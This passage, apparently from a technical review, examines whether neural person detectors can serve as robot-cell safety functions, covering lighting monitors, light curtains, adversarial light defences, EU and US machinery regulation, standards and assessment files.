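Bermuth and colleagues describe detection as 100 per cent reliable in their short test, but they place the system in Category B, the lowest structural category in ISO 13849-1. The three networks feed a single channel, the distance check has no backup, and the built-in tests find fewer than 60 per cent of dangerous faults. The researchers expect difficult lighting to affect all three networks and suggest controlling the factory's lighting, but they report no test in poor light. Using three networks therefore protects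 much better against mistakes that only one network makes than against a loss of the image that affects all three.

### A programmable light curtain

Ram, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains*, built a second kind of channel that does not have to recognise people. A mirror steers a thin sheet of near-infrared laser light while a camera reads its image one column at a time. The camera detects the laser light only where the sheet crosses the line of sight of the column being read. The software steers the mirror so that these crossing points form a virtual curtain around the moving robot. Anything that touches the curtain appears as a bright spot.

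The researchers installed two of these devices 3.35 m above a test area with four robot arms. They ran 20 trials with a person walking in and 20 with each of several thrown objects. The system detected the person and a cap every time, a paper ball 18 times and a LEGO block 15 times. Even a perfect result in 20 trials is compatible with a miss probability of up to 14 per cent.

With a curtain in a fixed position, the system detected an object after 42 milliseconds and the robot stopped after 374. With a curtain that followed the robot, the times were 143 and 475 milliseconds. These detection times match the length of a single frame, so they do not appear to include the delay from the system's filter against false stops. The filter lets the robot stop only after more than four consecutive frames with a bright spot, because interference from other sensors typically lasts two to four frames.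 At seven frames a second, five frames take 0.71 seconds, and a person can walk 1.1 m in that time. Ram and colleagues suggest stopping at the first bright spot where safety matters most, but then every burst of interference would cause a false stop.

The study contains no lighting tests, although it cites earlier work on the sensor's performance in different light. Ram and colleagues found the system less sensitive to dark objects. More laser power would help, but they ran the laser at 30 per cent of its maximum to protect people's eyes. Dark overalls could therefore impair this sensor and the colour camera at the same time.

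### Monitoring the light

A monitor stops the robot when the light is outside the envelope. No single measurement covers all the limits in the example cell.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Lux meters at several points | Light that is too weak or too strong | Infrared light, short pulses, patterns |
| Image check, region by region | Areas that are uniformly black or white | Faint patterns, low contrast |
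| Fast light sensor | Frequency and depth of flicker | Light aimed only at the lens |
| Fixed targets in the camera's view | Contrast and sharpness of a known pattern | Disturbances between the targets |

The image check has to work region by region to find local glare. If it divides the image into 576 squares of 60 by 60 pixels, a person at the far side of the example cell covers only about three squares. The monitor may therefore have to stop the robot when only a few squares turn white, so a reflection from a shiny tool can also stop it.

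Fixed targets test more of the system, since the camera has to produce a usable image of them. Ram and colleagues use a similar check for their laser. The device scans a white sheet once a second and switches itself off if the reflection is not as expected. Checking once a second would be too slow for changes in room light, because the example envelope requires a stop within 0.5 seconds.

A monitor that checks every frame at 30 frames a second makes 108,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in 100,000 checks stops the robot about once an hour. Requiring several flagged frames in a row before stopping the robot reduces these stops but delays the response to real glare.

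Now suppose the monitor catches 99 per cent of the scenes outside the envelope. The probability that a person enters in such light and goes unreported is

m = w × (1 − c) × q

Here w is the share of entries that occur outside the envelope, c is the share of those scenes that the monitor catches, and q is the detector's miss probability there. If 1 per cent of entries occur outside the envelope, the monitor catches 99 per cent of those scenes, and the detector misses everyone there, m is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 10⁻⁴, which is 1,000 times the limit.

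| Measures | Calculation | Missed entries | Multiple of the 10⁻⁷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 × 1 | 10⁻² | 100,000 |
| Monitor | 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |
| Monitor, and a blind that makes such light 100 times rarer | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| Monitor, blind, and a second channel that misses 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |
| The same, but a tenth of the remaining scenes also blind the second channel | 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

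In the last row, misses outside the envelope use up the whole limit, leaving none for misses in normal light. The monitor alone would have to catch 99.999 per cent of the scenes to reach 10⁻⁷. Demonstrating that would take about 300,000 independent scenes without a failure, compared with about 300 for 99 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that people enter equally often in the scenes the monitor catches and those it overlooks. Suppose it overlooks a reflection that appears at shift change, when entries are five times as frequent. The overlooked 1 per cent of scenes then accounts for almost 5 per cent of the entries outside the envelope, and misses rise nearly fivefold.

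An attacker can choose light that the monitor does not detect, such as a pulsed laser or a projected pattern that stays within the lux limits. A monitor therefore protects better against sunlight and broken lamps than against adversarial lighting.

### Controlling the light

Blinds, steady lamps and suitable camera settings prevent some of the bad light, so they can reduce both misses and stops. If all the lamps are LEDs run on a constant current, they do not flicker, so the exposure time does not have to match the mains frequency. An infrared filter on a colour camera blocks most near-infrared patterns.

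A depth camera needs infrared light, but a narrow filter can admit its projector's wavelength and exclude most sunlight. If sunlight were spread evenly between 780 and 1,100 nm, a filter 20 nm wide would admit one sixteenth of it. A shorter exposure can also reduce sunlight. If the projector sends all its light in a one-millisecond pulse and the camera exposes only during that pulse, the image contains a tenth as much sunlight as with a 10-millisecond exposure. The table continues the earlier example of 1,000 photons from the projector and 100,000 from the sun.

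| Arrangement | Photons from the projector | Photons from the sun | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 10 ms exposure | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 |
| Narrow filter | 1,000 | 6,250 | 12 |
| 1 ms pulse and exposure | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Both | 1,000 | 625 | 25 |

The shorter pulse has to be ten times as bright, so eye safety limits this method. Neither measure helps when someone shines a lamp of the same wavelength at the camera. A reflective vest also returns the projector's light as strongly as before.

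Software can reduce the effect of backlight by combining two images taken at different exposures. In the earlier example of dark overalls beside a sunlit window, a second image with 16 times the exposure would record the overalls in about 64 brightness levels instead of four. But if the exposures last 1 and 16 milliseconds, a walking person moves about 2.6 cm during the longer one, which blurs arms and hands.

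Physical controls also wear out or get switched off. Someone may raise a blind to let in fresh air, or replace a lamp with a cheaper one that flickers. A switch on the blind and a current sensor on the lamp can stop the robot in some of these cases. Without such checks, the blind in the worked example cannot be credited with making bad light 100 times rarer.

### Training for robustness

Robust training relies on the neural detector alone and aims to reduce the number of people it misses. The simplest method adds training images with varied lighting, either recorded in the robot cell or generated by relighting. It helps most in conditions similar to those images. In the *AegisBench* experiments, detectors trained on milder darkness still missed at least 81 per cent of people in the darkest images. By comparison, a monitor that stopped the robot in 99 per cent of such scenes would reduce the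 misses a hundredfold.

Training can also move the weakness elsewhere, as it did in experiments by Niu and colleagues and by Feng and Zhou. The engineer therefore has to repeat the tests in every lighting condition, including those the training did not target.

Adversarial training searches for harmful light during training and teaches the network to detect people in it:

min over w of E_t [ max over θ in Θ of L(w, θ, t) ]

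Here w is the network's weights, and L is the training error, which is large when the network misses the person. As in the attacker's search, θ is the light, Θ its permitted range and t the other conditions. The inner search finds the worst light for the current network, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that light. If the inner search takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation.

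The choice of Θ largely determines what the network learns. Training on tiny pixel changes alone does not make it robust to a dimming lamp. Searching over spotlights, shadows and projected patterns is closer to the conditions in a robot cell, but the inner search may fail to find the worst pattern. Adversarial training can also make a detector less accurate on ordinary images.

A separate program can look for adversarial patches, for example by searching for unusually dense patterns. When it finds one, the safest response is to stop the robot. But a company logo or a patterned jacket may trigger the program in every frame, which would keep the robot stopped for as long as the wearer is nearby.

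Another method makes several copies of each frame, covers a different part of each copy, and runs the detector on all of them. If a small adversarial patch is making the detector miss a person, the detector may find the person in a copy where the patch is covered. With 36 copies per frame, a system at 30 frames a second has to run the network 1,080 times a second. If the robot stops when the detector finds a person in any copy, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, up to 36 in 10,000 frames cause a false stop.

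An attacker who knows about either defence can search for a pattern that defeats both the detector and the defence. Covering parts of the image works only against small patches. The clothing pattern Huang and colleagues tested covered most of the body, so hiding the pattern would also hide most of the person.

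## Having the detector accepted as a safety function

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a robot cell declares that the cell is safe, but an independent testing body usually has to check a neural network that performs a safety function. In the United States, no government agency approves a robot cell before it starts operating, and the employer is responsible for its safety. Neither the EU nor the United States sets a miss rate or a number of test entries at which a neural person detector automatically passes.

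### Who decides in the European Union

The legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer is the company that makes a machine and sells it under its own name, such as an integrator. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use also counts.

The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the documents for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

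Part A of the regulation's first annex includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* states that a third party must assess everything in Part A. The third party is a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by an EU country. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, lists the assessment procedures, which include examining a sample of the product, checking a single unit and approving the manufacturer's whole quality system.

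The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it covers learning before sale as well as during use. A detector sold as a separate product would need a notified body under either reading, because Part B of the same annex covers protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard covers neural person detectors. The wording matters more for an integrator who builds a detector into a single cell, because Part A mentions built-in systems and Part B does not.

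### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Several of the regulation's general requirements affect a neural person detector.

| Requirement | Meaning for the detector |
|---|---|
| Protective devices stay fully effective or give a stop command | The robot stops when the light leaves the envelope |
| Control systems withstand outside influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts | The design deals with glare and with lamps aimed at the camera |
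| The manufacturer identifies and protects critical software and data | Nobody can change the weights, threshold or camera settings unnoticed |
| The machine records changes to its software | A log shows each new checksum |
| The log of safety software versions goes back five years | An assessor can find out which network was running on a given day |
| Self-evolving systems keep data on safety decisions for one year | The system stores detections and stop signals |

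The requirement to stay effective or stop matches the "detect or stop" rule in the example lighting envelope. The regulation's "Lighting" section concerns light for people. It prohibits irritating dazzle and dangerous stroboscopic effects and does not mention cameras.

The section on protection against corruption deals with software, data and connected hardware. It covers replacing the network's weights, but probably not projecting a pattern onto the floor, which leaves the software and stored data unchanged. The requirement for control systems is broader and covers "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", whatever the method. A manufacturer could argue that an attack with light is not foreseeable, because nobody has documented one on a working robot cell. The growing number of published experiments weakens that argument.

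A worker who points a lamp at the camera to prevent needless stops is a clearer case. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and protective devices must not be easy to bypass.

### How the AI Act now applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied to many learned safety components alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026, and only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports in its news item *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

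The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, robustness, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the legal text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The AI Act's robustness rules mention inputs designed to make a model err. If the Commission keeps that wording, machinery law will explicitly cover adversarial examples, which include adversarial light.

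EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, includes a vision system that detects humans among the examples in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP expects manufacturers to need one conformity assessment instead of two, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Meanwhile, manufacturers can use harmonised standards for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements.

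For up to 18 months from January 2027, a neural detector may therefore have to meet the general requirements without detailed rules for AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessment on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also consider the state of science and technology. On that advice, a manufacturer should consider research on adversarial light even though machinery standards do not mention it.

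The Omnibus also clarifies when AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system used solely for convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone. A neural detector that only slows the robot early is therefore probably not a safety component if a laser scanner would still stop the robot from full speed in time. If the designer relied on the detector to shorten the scanner's field, the detector is a safety component regardless of how the manufacturer labels it.

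### The position in the United States

OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. Its general rule on machine guarding requires employers to protect people from moving machinery, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The main robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the American version of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

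Private laboratories such as UL certify safety equipment, and customers often ask for a certificate. An employer could still install a neural detector without one, but after an accident would have to explain why the detector seemed reliable enough. That would require much the same evidence as a European manufacturer needs.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

| Document | Status | Use for a neural person detector |
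|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, published in January 2024 | Concepts and methods, but no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor, still in preparation in 2025 | Intended to add requirements, guidance and examples |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for road vehicles, published in December 2024 | A model for managing data and building a safety argument |
| IEC 62998-1 | Approved in May 2026 for registration as a final draft | Requirements for safety sensors, including ones that classify people |

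ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how much the AI can influence a safety function. AI that makes decisions within the function is at the most critical level, while AI that only affects how often the function has to act is at a lower one. The technology class describes whether engineers can assess the AI with existing safety standards, need additional methods to do so, or have no adequate methods.

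A neural detector that stops the robot would have the most critical usage level. It would need, at a minimum, methods beyond those in ISO 13849-1, because that standard does not explain how to check learned weights. The same network would have a lower usage level if a laser scanner stopped the robot independently of the network.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised a draft of the report. They objected that its technology classes depend on existing safety standards, although the report was needed because those standards do not cover AI. They also pointed out that its usage levels ignore the machine's actual risk. A detector beside a small, slow arm therefore has the same level as one beside a large welding robot. They found the chapter on the properties and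 risks of AI systems more useful for assessment.

The planned TS 22440 matters because nobody can certify a product against a technical report that has no requirements. Until its parts are published, a manufacturer can use the drafts for guidance but cannot claim conformity with them.

ISO/PAS 8800 can be used to organise the evidence. It describes an AI lifecycle from safety requirements through data, development and testing to monitoring in use. It also requires an assurance argument linking each safety claim to the assumptions and evidence behind it. But it applies only to road vehicles, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a robot cell is safe.

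### Security requirements and adversarial light

The draft of IEC 62998-1, previewed in iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 62998-1:2026* (2026), adds requirements for controlling hazards from security vulnerabilities and refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. That series mainly concerns access to networks, devices and software, which an attacker with a projector doesn't need. Unless the new requirements cover optical interference, a manufacturer might meet them with passwords and signed software while leaving the detector vulnerable to adversarial lighting.

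Other parts of the draft give an assessor a stronger basis for asking about adversarial light, especially its definition of failure to danger, which covers a missed person whether the sun or a projector caused the miss. The draft's limits on detection loss caused by the environment help less, because they depend on demand rates, which cannot predict how often someone will attack. The assessor could instead ask who could shine a lamp into the camera's field of view, and what the robot does if someone does.

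### The dispute over AI in safety functions

Testers at Germany's accident insurers doubt that anyone can yet prove a neural network safe. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, argues that classical methods cannot rigorously prove safety because tiny changes in conditions can greatly affect a network's decision. Nobody can test every condition, and it is often unclear how the network reaches its decisions. His examples of what a robust system must withstand include changes in brightness and contrast.

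Beckers recommends using AI in assistance systems for now. Under GS-BAU-70, a set of test principles from German testing bodies, an assistance system formally contributes nothing to the required risk reduction, so the machine must be safe without it. DGUV Test's *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021) takes the same position and warns that AI must not give a false impression of safety. Where possible, users should see when the system is approaching its limits. In a robot cell, a warning light could show that low sun is about to put the camera outside its envelope.

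However, people may still come to rely on an assistance system. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with*, give the example of a learned system that sounds a warning when someone enters a danger zone. They consider it acceptable alongside conventional guards, but explicitly exclude its effects on operators' behaviour. A worker who has heard the warning every day for a year may take silence to mean the zone is safe.

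Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS want to develop learned detectors that can perform safety functions, because conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. Kurzidem and colleagues divide the work into defining safety requirements, collecting data, choosing an algorithm, evaluating its performance and reducing the remaining risks, and they repeat these steps as they find failures.

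A careful process does not by itself prove that a detector rarely misses people. Mattiuzzo and colleagues note that nuclear technology and aviation have long used structured safety arguments, which provide strong circumstantial evidence rather than absolute proof. But they want someone to show first that the criteria for such arguments are complete and reliable. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes the prototype that the researchers presented to robot users and TÜV, a German testing organisation, in late 2025. The prototype adds conventional motion detection to catch people whose appearance the network does not recognise. *PROTECT* calls the safety of AI components "an open issue". If both methods use the same camera, glare could make both fail at once.

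Michael Bearman takes the strictest position, in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026). Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive, but wants safety systems to stay independent of it. The best reason is that an independent sensor can stop the machine even when the AI fails in a way nobody predicted.

That is a good reason not to let AI override a conventional sensor, but a weaker reason to exclude AI altogether. Conventional sensors also miss people, such as someone wearing fur, which returns a weak ultrasonic echo. A neural detector that can only trigger additional stops could catch some of these people, provided the designer does not shrink the protective field in return. DGUV Test is more flexible. It prefers conventional technology wherever that can do the job, and expects to revise this preference as AI improves.

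The harder case is a robot that has to keep moving near vehicles but stop for people, where the network's decision can remove a stop. Mattiuzzo and colleagues set four conditions for accepting a learned safety function in a driverless vehicle, which would also suit this case:

- developers have a recognised method for building the software;
- assessors have a way to check the algorithm's reliability;
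- the whole function reaches its required performance level with the AI included;
- a check after each round of learning confirms that the function stays within the limits in the risk assessment.

The last condition is easy to meet if the weights are fixed and every new version goes through the same tests. ISO/PAS 8800 and IEC TS 62998-3 partly meet the first, although neither is a harmonised machinery standard. The other two remain the main obstacles at PL d, because a direct demonstration requires about 30 million independent entries and the shortcuts depend on assumptions that lighting can invalidate. The testers' caution is therefore better supported when the network alone decides whether the robot stops, while the staged approach is more convincing when another sensor limits the consequences of a missed detection.

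### The file an assessor would expect

No standard prescribes a complete file on lighting for a neural person detector. The table shows what one could contain for the example cell.

| Part of the file | Contents | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting envelope | Limits for all seven properties, and the combinations that can occur | Measurements from different seasons and shifts |
| Target | 10⁻⁷ missed entries, minus the hardware's share of the budget | The number of entries per hour in the real cell |
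| Test records | Light, clothing, path, exposure, scores and result for each entry | Separate people and days, and a final test set the developers never used |
| Known failures | Every condition that caused repeated misses | How often it occurs, and which measure deals with it |
| Monitors | What each one measures and how fast it stops the robot | Tests with local glare as well as darkness |
| Limits of use | Permitted lamps and clothing, position of the blind and welding curtain | Whether the robot stops when someone breaks a limit |
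| Rules for changes | Who may change what, and which tests follow | The log of lamps, settings and checksums |

The file should document known failures as thoroughly as successful tests. If the detector missed people 30 times in 200 worst-case trials and the file doesn't mention it, the assessor cannot tell whether the engineer fixed the problem or left it out.

An assurance argument connects a claim to its evidence and assumptions. For example, an engineer might claim that low sun from the west window will not make the detector miss someone entering. The evidence would be a test showing that the robot stops when someone opens the blind, and entries recorded with the blind closed and the sun low. The claim assumes that the closed blind blocks the sun. If a slat breaks, the switch may still indicate that the blind is closed, so the file also needs an inspection interval or a test of the glare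 monitor with a damaged blind.

Evidence from simulation or earlier use needs particular care. The draft of IEC 62998-1 has a mandatory annex on creating and checking simulation models, but it does not address "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a component's service record. A manufacturer that has run the detector alongside laser scanners in a thousand cells would therefore have to agree with the assessor on how much weight to give that record.

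### Retesting after a change

The Machinery Regulation has a legal test for a "substantial modification", but it is too narrow to decide when to repeat lighting tests. An unplanned change has to create a hazard or increase a risk, and also require certain new protective measures. Replacing a lamp would rarely meet this definition, although it could make the detector miss people. The file therefore needs its own rules, such as these:

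| Change | Minimum check before the robot runs again |
|---|---|
| Lamp of the same model | Illuminance and flicker at the original measuring points |
| Different lamp or dimmer | The same, plus colour, infrared and every test condition these affect |
| Camera of the same model | Position, focus, settings, fixed targets, and entries in the dimmest and brightest conditions |
| Different camera, lens or exposure control | All lighting tests |
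| New weights, threshold or number format | Replay of saved entries, all lighting tests and a new final test set |
| New floor paint, work clothes or layout | The contrast, direction and shadow conditions that have changed |

A short retest can reveal only a large deterioration. If new lamps raise the miss probability to 10 per cent in one condition, 20 independent entries have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one miss. If they raise it to 1 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent, even though that miss probability is 100,000 times the limit. The engineer should compare confidence scores as well as misses, because a general fall in scores can show a problem before anyone goes undetected.

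If the original approval depended on millions of entries in other cells, that evidence does not apply to a network with new weights. The manufacturer can run the new network in the background and compare its results with the old one's, but should not let it control the robot until the new network has its own evidence. A manufacturer that wants to update its network every month will find it very hard to support a strict target this way.

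### From a prototype to an approved detector

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology written with the Swedish research institute RISE, shows how much work is needed to produce such a file once a prototype exists. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a camera system for the gate to a rotating machine. If the network recognises an authorised person with at least 95 per cent confidence, the gate unlocks and the machine switches to a low-energy mode.

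One study followed principles from ISO 13849-1 and ISO/PAS 8800. It included a hazard analysis, written safety requirements, a stored checksum for every image, and an assurance argument. The best versions of the network averaged about 97 per cent accuracy in identifying people over five runs. A version trained on cropped greyscale images reached only 86 per cent.

| | Prototype at the gate | Detector in the example cell |
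|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise authorised people | Report everyone who enters |
| Expected use | Ten times a year | Ten entries an hour |
| Time allowed | About 15 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Error target | At most 1% of unauthorised people admitted | At most 10⁻⁷ of entries missed |
| Light | Steady indoor lamps, preferably 600 to 900 lx | 100 to 3,000 lx, with limits on six other properties |
| Data | 1,800 images, with three people and an "unknown" class | Entries by many people in varied clothing |
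| Final test | Images from the same collection | New people and recordings |

An error rate of 1 per cent means one mistake every ten years at a gate with ten attempts a year, but one every ten hours at a gate with ten entries an hour. The 97 per cent accuracy figure combines errors that admit the wrong person with harmless ones that keep out the right person, so it is not a detection rate. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson point out that versions with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how often they make the dangerous kind of error.

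When the network is unsure, the gate stays locked, so poor light will often cause only inconvenience. In a robot cell, a person detector that finds nobody normally lets the robot keep running, so many failures that are harmless at the gate would be dangerous there, even with the same network design and the same careful documentation.

The thesis used images collected under varied light but did not break down its results by light level. The system has no independent monitor or second channel, and the thesis describes it as "a conceptual demonstration rather than a certifiable safety product". To turn it into a detector for the example cell, a team would have to change the task from recognising a few people to finding anyone, define the envelope, build the monitors and collect almost all the test evidence from scratch.
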